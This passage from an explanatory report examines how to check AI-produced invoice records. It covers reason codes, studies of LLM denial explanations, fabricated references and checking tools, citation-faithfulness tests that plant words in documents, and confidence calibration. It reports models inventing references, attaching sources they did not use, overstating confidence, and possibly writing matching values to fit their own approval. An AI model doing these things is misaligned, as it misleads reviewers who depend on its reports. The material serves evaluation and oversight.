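A high comprehensiveness score indicates a faithful reason because removing the reason changes the result. A low sufficiency score also indicates a faithful reason because the reason alone is enough to produce the result. Suppose *s* is 0.99 with both differences, 0.98 with either one alone and 0.05 with neither. QUANTITY_DIFFERS then scores 0.01 on both measures, which is close to ideal for sufficiency and very poor for comprehensiveness.

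Shanklin and colleagues attribute the conflict to ambiguity in the explanation. "The quantity differs" might mean that the difference was enough to justify the hold, or that the payment would have gone through without it. They advise deciding which meaning is intended, given how the explanation will be used, and then choosing a test for that meaning. Sufficiency seems the better test for a reviewer deciding whether to keep the hold, while comprehensiveness matters more for one who has to tell the supplier what to correct. Recording both codes would score well on both tests, at 0.94 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency.

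### Right reason, wrong advice

A supplier who is told that an invoice was held because of the quantity may correct it and resubmit, only to have the invoice held again because of the price. The first reason was true, but it was useless as advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) measured how often LLMs give explanations like this. The study converted seven sets of rules into programs, four for access to computer systems and three for US benefits (food assistance, public housing and student aid). The programs decided each request, and 20 LLMs wrote a total of 141,750 explanations of the denials.

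In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact bars admission. Gemma-4-12B, a small open-weight model, cited only the assets as the reason for denial. A family that reduced its assets and applied again would be denied again if it still owned the home.

Arunkumar counts an explanation as valid if changing the facts it cites, but not what the person asked for, could reverse the decision. A single reason is valid only if it shares a fact with every other reason for the denial. In six of the seven rule systems, at least 95% of the denials with two or more reasons had no single valid reason.

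| Models | Valid explanations when several reasons applied |
|---|---|
| Five frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 92–99% |
| Four open models, 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44–97% |
| Eleven open models, 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23–70% |

More capable models do better, but the frontier models' average fell to 84% for denials with four or more reasons. The measure is also lenient, because an explanation gets credit if any change to the cited facts would work, even one the explanation never suggests. When three of the smaller models had to say exactly what the person should change, their advice worked in only 17% to 21% of cases.

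Checking whether the cited reasons were true did no better than chance at finding the bad explanations. LLM judges had the same problem when Arunkumar asked them about correctness, and they rated 84% to 89% of explanations highly. Two of the three judges did much better when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.67.

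Asking for every applicable rule helped all 14 open models that had much room to improve, by 14 to 61 percentage points. The explanations became longer, and most of the smaller models cited more irrelevant facts. Giving three models the full list of reasons computed by the program worked even better, with 95% of explanations valid on average. Gemma-4-31B fell from 97% to 58% when it saw the request and the decision but not the rules. A firm that has one system decide and an LLM explain the result afterwards would probably have the same problem.

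The paper has one author and uses synthetic cases, which don't reflect how often real applicants have several grounds for denial. Another LLM identified the reasons in each explanation, though its verdicts agreed with a human's on 95% of a sample of 200. These limitations don't affect the basic lesson for the invoice schema, which allows only one reason code. If the schema accepted a list, software could record every difference it found.

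### What explanations do to reviewers

A faithful reason may still not improve the reviewer's decision. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus and colleagues (2021) gave fraud analysts real transactions in three stages: the data alone, the data with a model's score, then both with an explanation from one of three attribution methods. The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. Their accuracy was lower when they also saw the score, and the explanations made up only part of the difference.

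Amarasinghe and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, reworked that study to resemble the analysts' real job more closely and found no evidence that the explanations added anything. The different results are a good reason not to put much weight on any single experiment of this kind, including theirs.

Explanations can also make people more willing to accept errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) paired participants with an AI about as accurate as they were on three tasks. The AI's help improved their results. Adding explanations didn't improve them further, but made participants more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

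*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) plausibly argues that results differ because people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. How often they accepted wrong answers depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake.

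A later experiment with LLM answers fits both findings. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested 308 people and found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies, presumably because they noticed the inconsistencies. Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability*, reviewed earlier studies and similarly concluded that explanations help mainly when they let a person verify the answer.

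These results suggest that a bare MATCHES_ORDER could be worse than no code, because it gives the reviewer a reason to approve without making the order easier to check. However, they come from mazes and quiz questions, which differ greatly from accounts payable, and a clerk who is accountable for a wrong payment may check more carefully.

### Codes that a reviewer can check

MATCHES_ORDER is useful only if it refers to a comparison the reviewer can repeat. It currently doesn't identify the order or what matched. Someone could defend the code as partly true, because the supplier and unit price do match the order. A better definition would require the supplier, quantity, unit price and delivery charge all to match a numbered purchase order, and the record would show the values side by side.

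| Code | What the reviewer can repeat |
|---|---|
| MATCHES_ORDER | Unclear, because the code doesn't specify which fields matched |
| QUANTITY_DIFFERS, ordered 2, invoiced 3 | One comparison between two documents |
| ORDER_PROBLEM | A search through every field of the order |
| MEETS_POLICY | Nothing, unless the code names the policy |
| OTHER | Nothing, unless someone adds a note |

Software should fill in those values from the documents where it can, and set the reason code by comparing them. If the model supplies the values, it may write "ordered 3, invoiced 3" to match its approval even when the documents differ. A reviewer would catch the error only by opening the order.

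The law is a poor guide to wording reason codes. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" without explaining that the period was too short. The equivalent code for the invoice would be QUANTITY, which would leave the reviewer to work out whether the supplier had billed for too many units or too few. MEETS_POLICY resembles the reference to internal policies that Regulation B treats as insufficient.

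Overlapping codes mainly make the counts unreliable. If the list contained both ORDER_PROBLEM and QUANTITY_DIFFERS, the model could use either for the invented invoice, and might switch between them from one month to the next. An apparent fall in quantity errors could then reflect only a change in labelling. The firm could remove the broader code or instruct the system to use it only when no narrower one applies.

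Catch-all codes are harder to avoid because no list covers every case. OTHER should mean that the reason isn't on the list, while CANNOT_DETERMINE should mean that the evidence is missing. Similarly, under the CFPB commentary, a lender that had enough information to reach a decision cannot give "incomplete application" as its reason. Every OTHER should include a short note, and if the same reason keeps appearing in the notes, the firm can give it its own code.

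## Citations and what a reviewer can verify with them

From a good reason code, the reviewer learns which comparison to repeat, and from a citation, where to look. The invented record cites "Invoice, page 1", and that page does contain a 30-day payment term, but the due date of 2 April may still be wrong. To decide whether a citation is correct, a reviewer has to answer six questions, each of which needs its own check.

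| Question | Check | How the check fails | Answer for the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look-up by identifier or title | The database lacks a real source or lists a false one | Yes |
| Does the quoted passage occur in it? | Exact string match | Scanning errors, or a short phrase that occurs elsewhere | "30 days" does, but the record quotes nothing |
| Does the passage support the statement? | Entailment model | It sees the wrong passage or too little context | Only that the supplier wants payment in 30 days |
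| Is the source reliable and current? | Human reading | The reader doesn't know what has replaced it | The invoice is genuine, but the contract may override it |
| Did the model leave out contrary evidence? | Fresh search | The search misses the same documents | Yes, the contract's 45 days |
| Did the model use the source? | Removal test | Another source supplies the same fact, or only the wording changes | Unknown without a rerun |

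Page 1 is useful for the questions that software can answer most easily, but not for the most important question about the due date, which is whether the contract overrides it.

### Looking up the source

To check a scholarly reference, software looks up its identifier in a database, usually a DOI (a permanent code for a publication), and compares the title and authors it finds with those in the reference. If the reference has no identifier, the software searches for the title. The invoice is easier to check because the firm holds all the documents. The software only has to confirm that the file exists and has a page 1.

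Fabricated references are mainly a problem when a model writes them from memory. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of papers in 40 fields of computer science and searched for every title. Of the 331,809 references they could extract, 50.3% matched no paper. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | References | No matching paper |
|---|---|---|
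| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 27,973 | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28,800 | 21.8% |
| GPT-5 | 28,366 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27,102 | 59.5% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 16,094 | 94.9% |

A reviewer today would probably see much lower rates than these. All 13 models date from September 2025 or earlier. The prompt also demanded 10, 20 or 30 references in a strict JSON format, which can push a model to invent values, as a schema with required fields does. Web search made no consistent difference, but the researchers ran it through an outside service that may not have activated the vendors' full search tools. The share of invalid references rose from 27.6% for those dated 2000 to 98.8% for those dated 2025, which fits the idea that the models were guessing at papers absent from their training data.

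Far fewer fabricated references reach print. Xu and colleagues also checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences, and found at least one invalid reference in 604 papers (1.07%). The share was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% for 2020 to 2024. Some of these errors have nothing to do with AI. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, possibly because a conference website's "cite" button supplied it.

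Other fields show a similar rise. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with fabricated references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 17 fabricated references in one conference's 2026 proceedings, up from 3 the year before. In law, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) cites *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court sanctioned attorneys for submitting judicial decisions that an AI system had made up.

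*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarizes two large estimates of fabricated references in medicine, which disagree. Topaz and colleagues' audit in *The Lancet* covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers in PubMed Central and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. One paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues put the 2025 rate in the same archive at 0.27%. If that is a share of references, and a paper has about 50, there is one fabricated reference for about every seven papers.

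Different methods probably explain most of the gap. Topaz and colleagues verified only references with an identifier, so they missed any invented reference without one. They counted a reference as fabricated if its identifier led to a different work and its title appeared in no major database. Zhao and colleagues counted the increase in unmatched titles since before LLMs, which could include real works that the databases don't index. The true rate presumably lies between the two. Neither study shows that an LLM wrote any particular reference.

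### False alarms in reference checking

Badalova and Mayr tested five reference-checking tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, ranging from wrong DOIs to works that nobody could find.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
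| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Because fabricated references are rare in most documents, RefChecker is less useful than its apparent lead over the other tools suggests. Suppose 10 of 1,000 references are fabricated. At the rates in the table, RefChecker would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 500 good ones. A reviewer who has opened 20 sound references in a row may well stop checking. These rates come from a small sample of three documents, and the false alarm rate depends heavily on how cleanly the software can extract references from a PDF.

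A more thorough search reduces the problem. The tool that Xu and colleagues built tries several databases, then the open web, then has an LLM reread the reference in case the software misread it. It flagged only 2,530 of the 2.2 million references, but 1,301 of those were real papers and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources. Sixteen people needed about a month to sort them.

Look-ups also let false references through. Xu and colleagues compared only titles, so a real title with invented authors would pass. They also found a reference that Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite it. Its volume and page numbers don't fit the journal, and the journal's archives contain no such paper. Each new paper that copies the reference makes it look more genuine.

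Asking an LLM whether a reference is real does not seem to be a good way to check. When 13 models judged 100 references, half of them invalid, they averaged 38% accuracy. This is strange, because calling every reference valid would have scored 50%. Perhaps the references were unusually deceptive, or the scoring counted unusable answers as wrong. Either way, the result gives no reason to trust the models' verdicts.

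### Finding the passage and testing what it supports

Many business systems give the model documents to cite. The cited source then nearly always exists, and the more likely error is that it doesn't support the claim.

An exact string match tests whether a quotation occurs in the source. The invented record contains no quotation, so there is nothing to search for. If the schema added a field for one, the model might return "Payment due within 30 days", which software could find on page 1. The match should ignore line breaks and extra spaces, but allowing other differences is risky with numbers. Xu and colleagues accept a title if it is at least 90% similar to a real one, measured by how many characters differ. By that standard, "Payment due within 80 days" would also match the invoice, because only one of its 26 characters is different. A quotation as short as "30 days" might match an unrelated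 sentence, such as one about returning damaged goods.

A matching quotation can still fail to support the statement. An entailment model takes a passage and a statement and classifies whether the passage establishes the statement. Given an invoice date and a 30-day term, such a model would probably accept "payment is due on 2 April 2026", since the arithmetic is right. It would also accept "the supplier asks for payment within 30 days". Only the second statement is safe, because the contract could set a different due date and the model doesn't have the contract. The check is therefore more useful when each statement is worded as narrowly as its source allows.

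Samsonau (2026), in *sciwrite-lint*, describes a program that applies an entailment check to research papers:

1. It downloads the cited paper, if a free copy exists.
2. It picks out the sections closest in meaning to the claim.
3. It gives the claim and those sections to a small LLM, which judges whether they support it.
4. If the answer is no, it narrows the text to specific sentences, confirms that they occur in the paper, and asks again.

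The method can fail at any of these steps. In Samsonau's account, a typical paper has 50 references, and the program can download the full text of 30. If the second step picks the wrong section, the LLM may reject a sound citation. It may also accept a bad one, for example when the cited paper states a result in its introduction but withdraws it in a later section that the LLM never receives.

It is hard to tell how often this happens because the published tests mostly measured something else. The program found 67 of the 68 errors Samsonau inserted, but those were broken cross-references and citations with no entry in the bibliography, which software can find without reading any source. In a second test, Claude Sonnet judged 379 of the program's warnings and called 14% correct, 60% false alarms and 26% uncertain. Most of these warnings were about whether a reference existed, and Samsonau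 has since changed how the program matches titles.

Human authors also make unsupported citations. Samsonau cites a 2017 review in which Mogull combined 15 studies of medical articles and estimated a quotation error rate of 14.5%. Most of the errors were serious, meaning that the source did not support the claim, contradicted it or was unrelated to it. An AI system with the same error rate would be no worse than the literature it learned from, though most people would judge it more harshly.

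Citation measurements for AI answers often test something narrower than whether a source supports a claim. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model on 7,405 questions that each require facts from more than one document. Human annotators had marked which documents contain those facts. The model's citations scored 71.6% for agreement with the annotators' choices, on a measure that penalizes both missing and surplus documents, but only 53.5% of its answers were right. Citing the right documents evidently doesn't guarantee a right answer. The citation score compares only document titles, so it can't show whether a passage supports the sentence that cites it.

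### Old sources and missing ones

Software can catch some unreliable sources by checking them against a list of known problems. Samsonau's program compares each DOI with the Retraction Watch database, which holds about 60,000 entries on retracted papers. Such a list helps only after someone has found and recorded the problem. The outdated procedure in the *TRACE* case was an authentic company document and would have passed any check that didn't include the newer policy.

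Someone who knows the subject may notice what a reference list omits, but apparent authority can mislead people too. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) rated 1,517 references from nine chat systems by hand. Qwen's references ranked second for source authority but last for relevance and accuracy. Fabricated references may partly explain this. The researchers gave them the lowest marks for accuracy and relevance but judged their authority from the details supplied, so an invented article in a respected journal could still score well for authority.

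A fresh search is the main defence against omitted evidence. For the due date, the software could search the firm's files for every document that sets a payment term for this supplier, without starting from the page the model cited. That search would find the contract, whereas a search for "30 days" would only find more documents that match the invoice. The broader search can still fail if the contract says "net 45" and the software looks for "payment term", or if the signed copy is in somebody's inbox. Rerunning the model's own search is even weaker, because whatever made it miss the contract the first time will probably make it miss the contract again.

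Unlike the other checks, such as reading page 1, the search for documents that might contradict that page has no natural end. A firm could limit the search in advance by listing the documents to consult for each field, such as the contract and any amendments for a due date.

### Whether the model used the source

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful if the cited document causally influenced the statement. A correct citation can still be unfaithful, because the model may have produced the answer from memory or from another document and then attached a source that looked suitable.

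Where the model got the total hardly matters for a single payment, because the reviewer can approve it if page 1 establishes it. The source matters more for predicting the next error. Suppose the model had learned the 30-day term from the supplier's earlier invoices and cited page 1 by default. The citation would look right until the supplier changed its terms, and then the model might still return 30 days.

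One way to test faithfulness is to plant words from the answer in the wrong document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) did this with Command R+, a model built to cite its sources. The model cited random documents containing the planted statement in 116 of 936 cases (12%).

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tried the same idea with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and planted only four words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article on Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still there.

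This happened for 52 of 371 statements (14.0%) on one set of questions, and for 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% on three others. Three versions of the model with extra training in finding correct answers did no better overall. The researchers conclude that on questions about Wikipedia articles, roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful. That goes a little further than the test, which shows that matching words can move a citation but doesn't show where the original answer came from.

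Khan and Bhuyan also show that such a test can easily mislead. In one variant, they planted the words in a document that the answer already cited for a different sentence, and the model cited that document again in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the planted words, it did so in 100% of cases. Any experiment that changes the input needs a comparison run with the original input.

### Removing documents one at a time

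A removal test is more direct. The software deletes one document, runs the model again and compares the results. The invented invoice example has three documents, so the test would take four runs, one with all the documents and one with each document removed. If the due date stays at 2 April without the contract, the model probably didn't use the contract. A different date after deleting the invoice would show that the invoice affected the result.

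ProvenAI, the system that Faizan and Alharthi built, scores the influence of each document as

influence = 0.8 × (change in the words of the answer) + 0.2 × (change in the set of citations)

Both changes are measured on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (nothing in common). The first is one minus the share of the two answers' distinct words that appear in both, and the second is calculated the same way for citations.

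In Faizan and Alharthi's worked example, a model had to say whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It received ten documents, answered correctly that both were American, and cited the two documents that annotators had marked as correct. A check of the citations alone would have found no problem, but in the removal test one of the two cited documents fell below the threshold for influence, while seven uncited documents were above it. They suggest that documents about other American filmmakers may have made the model's answer more stable.

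This explains how a cited document can differ from the ones that shaped the answer, but it is weak evidence. The threshold is normally the median score in each example, so the method labels about half the documents as influential however high or low the scores are. The average score in this example was 0.97 out of 1. For ten documents to average that, each must have scored at least 0.65, including the cited document labelled as weak. Removing any one document seems to have changed most of the output. The researchers did not run the removal test on the full set of 7,405 questions because it would have needed about 11 runs per question, so there is no estimate of how common the pattern is.

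The formula also counts harmless changes of wording. Suppose the original answer is "due 2 April 2026". If removing a document changes it to "due 17 April 2026", the two answers share three of five distinct words, and the wording part of the score is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If the answer changes to "payment is due on 2 April 2026", they share four of seven, and the wording part is about 0.34. The rewording therefore scores slightly higher than the new date. For an output record, comparing the fields makes more sense.

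As with reason codes, the test can miss a real influence when another document has the same effect, such as a covering email that repeats the 30-day term. Deleting both documents would reveal the influence, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of documents.

### How often people open citations

The discussion so far assumes that reviewers check the citations. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 undergraduates to use nine chat systems and judge the accuracy of the answers. On every system, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

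The low rates are striking because those students had been told to evaluate accuracy. But a wrong answer about why leaves change color would have had no consequences for them. Twelve people are also too few to rank the systems, and the versions tested date from July 2025 or earlier.

People with more at stake don't necessarily look more carefully. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of the 30 respondents who review papers for journals or conferences (76.7%) said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. The real share who don't check thoroughly may be higher, because people tend to exaggerate their diligence in surveys. Still, skipping checks is more understandable for a reviewer with 50 references and one evening than for a clerk with a three-document invoice.

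Biswas and Lin studied 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chats. In 368,644 of these, the user replied to an answer that contained something checkable. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of those replies. This rate isn't comparable to a 12% click rate. Asking "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although it sends the question back to the system that may have made the mistake. The data also don't record clicks, so someone who opened a source and was satisfied would count as having simply accepted the answer.

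Answers often appealed to sources without giving the reader one to open. Phrases that invoke research, reports or experts appeared in 31.9% of the 368,644 answers, while web addresses appeared in 1.33%. In a small check, the software that detected those phrases was right only about two-thirds of the time, which would lower the first figure to about 21%. Some links may also have been lost when users exported their chats. The gap is still wide, and an answer that begins "according to official guidance" gives a reader confidence without anything to verify.

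### Two opposite effects

A citation makes an answer easier to check, but it also makes the answer more believable to someone who doesn't check. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that clickable sources, unlike the explanations they tested, raised people's reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. This suggests that the help with checking outweighs the added believability. However, Biswas and Lin mention earlier research in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the answer.

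Which effect wins should depend on how many people look and what they find. Let *a*₀ be the share of wrong answers that reviewers accept when there is no citation, and *a*₁ the share they accept when there is one but they don't open it. Let *p* be the share of citations they open, and *r* the share of errors they catch after opening one. With citations, the share of wrong answers accepted is

(1 − *p*) × *a*₁ + *p* × (1 − *r*)

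Suppose, for illustration, that *a*₀ is 60%, *a*₁ is 70% and *r* is 80%. If reviewers open 12% of citations, they accept 64% of the wrong answers, which is worse than having no citations. If they open 20%, the result is the same as having no citations. If they open half, they accept 45% of the wrong answers.

The invented due date is a worse case. Page 1 does show 30 days, so a reviewer who opens it will probably feel reassured, and *r* is close to zero. With *r* at zero and *p* at 12%, reviewers would accept about 74% of such errors. Opening the citation does more harm here than ignoring it. Encouraging reviewers to open citations more often would help them catch the error in the total, where the page shows 1,840, but not the invented date.

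### Making the source easier to check

A citation is easiest to check when the reviewer doesn't have to open it. For the total, the screen could show the relevant invoice line beside the returned value, so that 1,840 and 1,480 appear together. In Ouyang and Narechania's study, people hovered more often than they clicked, which suggests that people use previews more than links.

When the reviewer needs the document, the link should open it at the right passage and highlight it. A citation like "Invoice, page 1" is tolerable for a one-page invoice, but that level of detail would be nearly useless for a 60-page contract, where a clause number would save most of the searching.

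As with the values behind a reason code, software should copy the quotation from the document, using the location the model gives. The quotation should include the whole sentence, because "Payment within 30 days" means something else if the next words are "unless a contract provides otherwise".

For the due date, quoting the contract's term beside the invoice's would raise *r* for the error that can't be seen on page 1. If the software searched for a contract and found none, it should display that result, since a blank space could also mean that no search was done. Xu and colleagues similarly recommend that AI tools report "not found" when they can't locate a source.

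Adding more citations is less likely to help. In Ouyang and Narechania's tests, Claude returned exactly ten references for every question. A clerk who gets ten links for one due date will probably open one or two, and the contract may not be among them.

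## Where confidence scores come from and how to test them

The last field of the invented record is a confidence of 0.95. The model may have stated that number itself, or software may have calculated it from token probabilities or repeated runs, or with a separately trained program. These methods measure different things, and a firm can learn how far to trust any of them only by testing it. A test needs a definite claim to mark as right or wrong, and the record doesn't contain one.

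### What the 0.95 refers to

A confidence score of 0.95 on an invoice record could be the chance that the model read the total correctly, chose the right payment term or recommended the right action. A tester would check the total against the invoice, the payment term against the contract and the action against what a careful clerk would do. An invoice with a correctly read total may still need a hold, so counting successes among past records marked 0.95 would give a different rate for each meaning of the score.

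Scores for each field remove the ambiguity but are hard to combine into a score for the record. Multiplying four scores of 0.95 gives the 81% calculated earlier, but only if errors are independent. The share of entirely correct records would be 95% if the four errors always occurred together and 80% if no two ever did. Some errors are bound to occur together. A model that misread the invoiced quantity as two would probably get both the reason code and the action wrong.

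Goh and Mueller's benchmark shows that multiplying field accuracies can estimate the share of fully correct records well or badly. GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right when extracting personal data into records of 56 fields. Multiplying gives an estimate of about 30% fully correct records, but the actual share was 46%, so the errors clustered in some documents. Differences in difficulty between fields can't explain the gap, because for a given average accuracy they would lower the estimate. On financial news, with seven fields per record, the estimate was 69% and the actual share was 70%. A firm would have to check complete records to learn whether multiplying works for its own documents.

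Goh and Mueller's own method combines the scores of a record's *n* fields with a harmonic mean, *n* / Σ(1/*S*ᵢ), where *S*ᵢ is the score of field *i*. Scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10 have an ordinary mean of 0.67 but a harmonic mean of 0.25, so one doubtful field greatly lowers the record's score. The method then averages the harmonic mean with an LLM's scores for the whole record. The result is meant for finding errors, not for estimating the probability that the record is correct.

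### Measuring calibration with bins

If a score is calibrated, 95% of the records marked 0.95 are correct. To measure calibration, a tester sorts records with known answers into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its records that are correct.

Suppose 164 of 200 records marked 0.95 are correct. The observed rate is 82%, 13 points below the stated 95%. With 200 records, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With 20 records, the margin would be about 17 points, which is larger than the gap.

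The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), which weights the gap in each bin by the bin's share of the records:

ECE = Σ (|*B*ₘ| / *n*) × |accuracy(*B*ₘ) − confidence(*B*ₘ)|

Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of records in bin *m*, and *n* is the total. If the tester also had 100 records marked 0.60 and 66 of them were correct, the second gap would be 6 points and the ECE would be (200 × 13 + 100 × 6) / 300, or about 10.7 points.

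Errors within a bin can cancel out. If one supplier's 100 records marked 0.95 were all correct and another's 100 were correct 90% of the time, the bin would show no gap between confidence and accuracy. The result also depends on where the tester draws the bin boundaries, which is why ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score in *ConfidenceBench*. This is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The 200 records marked 0.95, of which 164 were right and 36 wrong, have a Brier score of 0.165. Marking them all 0.82 would improve it only to 0.148, because the right and wrong records would still have the same stated probability.

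### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is a confidence score's ability to rank wrong records below right ones. If 82% of a firm's records are correct and the software marks every one 0.82, the score is perfectly calibrated but can't help a reviewer decide which to check first. Software that gave 0.99 to every right record and 0.98 to every wrong one would rank them perfectly but be badly overconfident about the wrong ones.

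A common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct record scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A constant score gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Given enough checked records, software can calculate that records scored 0.95 were correct 82% of the time and display 0.82 instead. This recalibration leaves the order of the records almost unchanged, so it does little for a score that ranks them badly. Better ranking requires new information about which records are wrong.

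### The model's stated percentage

The least compute-intensive way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one, which adds a few tokens and works with any model. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) asked for an answer, a justification of up to 30 words and a whole number from 1 to 100 for the probability of being correct.

When a model states a confidence score, it generates that number as text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right. There is some evidence that the scores don't behave like probabilities. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave a confidence score for each of four mutually exclusive answers. The four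 scores should total 100%, but the average totals ranged from roughly 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as a user's.

Models typically fail by giving a confidence score near the top of the scale whatever the answer. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Recent large models vary much more. The table combines results from two papers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked agents questions about financial documents. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models had to name the author of a text.

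| Task and model | Mean stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Financial documents, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| Financial documents, Claude Fable 5 | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Naming an author, Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| Naming an author, GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| Naming an author, Gemini 4 Argon | 22.3% | 14.8% |
| Naming an author, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's result is close to the worked example. It rated all 123 of its answers at 90 or above, which would have given a reviewer very little to sort them by. Fable 5's ratings were more spread out, and 94.8% of the 97 answers it rated at 90 or above were right. But similar averages can hide a range of scores that is poorly calibrated. Only 13 of the 20 answers that Fable 5 rated from 80 to 89 were right. The test had only 41 synthetic questions, each asked three times, and the automatic grader marked some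 right answers wrong, which would make the models look more overconfident than they were.

Models were also overconfident in other recent tests, with exceptions. Choi and colleagues tested eight models on questions with images, and all were overconfident on average, Claude Sonnet 5 by 10.1 points and the worst model by 59.6. In *AgentTime* (2026), models estimated their own scores on programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 points, while Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points.

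*ConfidenceBench* tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were best, both at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was worst at 0.367. The paper concludes that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. That conclusion rests on a difference between the top two models that is too small to show in their published scores, and the Brier score partly measures accuracy. The result for Flash-Lite is clearer because its score was far worse than the random-guessing baseline.

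### Hedging words

A model can also express doubt in words such as "probably" or "I think". Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected people's ratings of such phrases and trained a small program to turn them into numbers. They tested models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. GPT-5's unprompted hedges had an AUC of 0.504, which is no better than chance. Its stated percentages ranked answers better (AUC 0.723) but had an ECE of 43 points.

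Telling the model to hedge when unsure can help a lot. With that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's wording had an AUC of 0.818 and an ECE of 20 points, compared with 0.492 and 49 points for its stated percentages. GPT-5 barely improved. Both models are old now, but a firm could easily repeat the comparison on its own records.

Hedges may also change their meaning from task to task. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured how consistently a model repeats its answer when it uses a given phrase. For GPT-5, estimates made on one part of a dataset were off by an average of 0.11 on the rest of that dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, at 0.08 and 0.12. These figures concern agreement among a model's own answers, so a model could use "probably" with the same consistency on every dataset and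 still usually be wrong when it does.

### Token probabilities

Software can also compute a confidence score from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote, usually by averaging their logarithms. This requires no extra model calls, but the provider has to reveal the probabilities. They were not available for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro when Goh and Mueller tested those models.

The two possible due dates, 2026-04-02 and 2026-04-17, differ only in the day. Suppose the date takes five tokens, and the model gives each of the first four a probability of 1 but gives "02" a probability of 0.6. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.6^(1/5), or about 0.90, which overstates the date's probability because the average includes four tokens that are the same in both dates.

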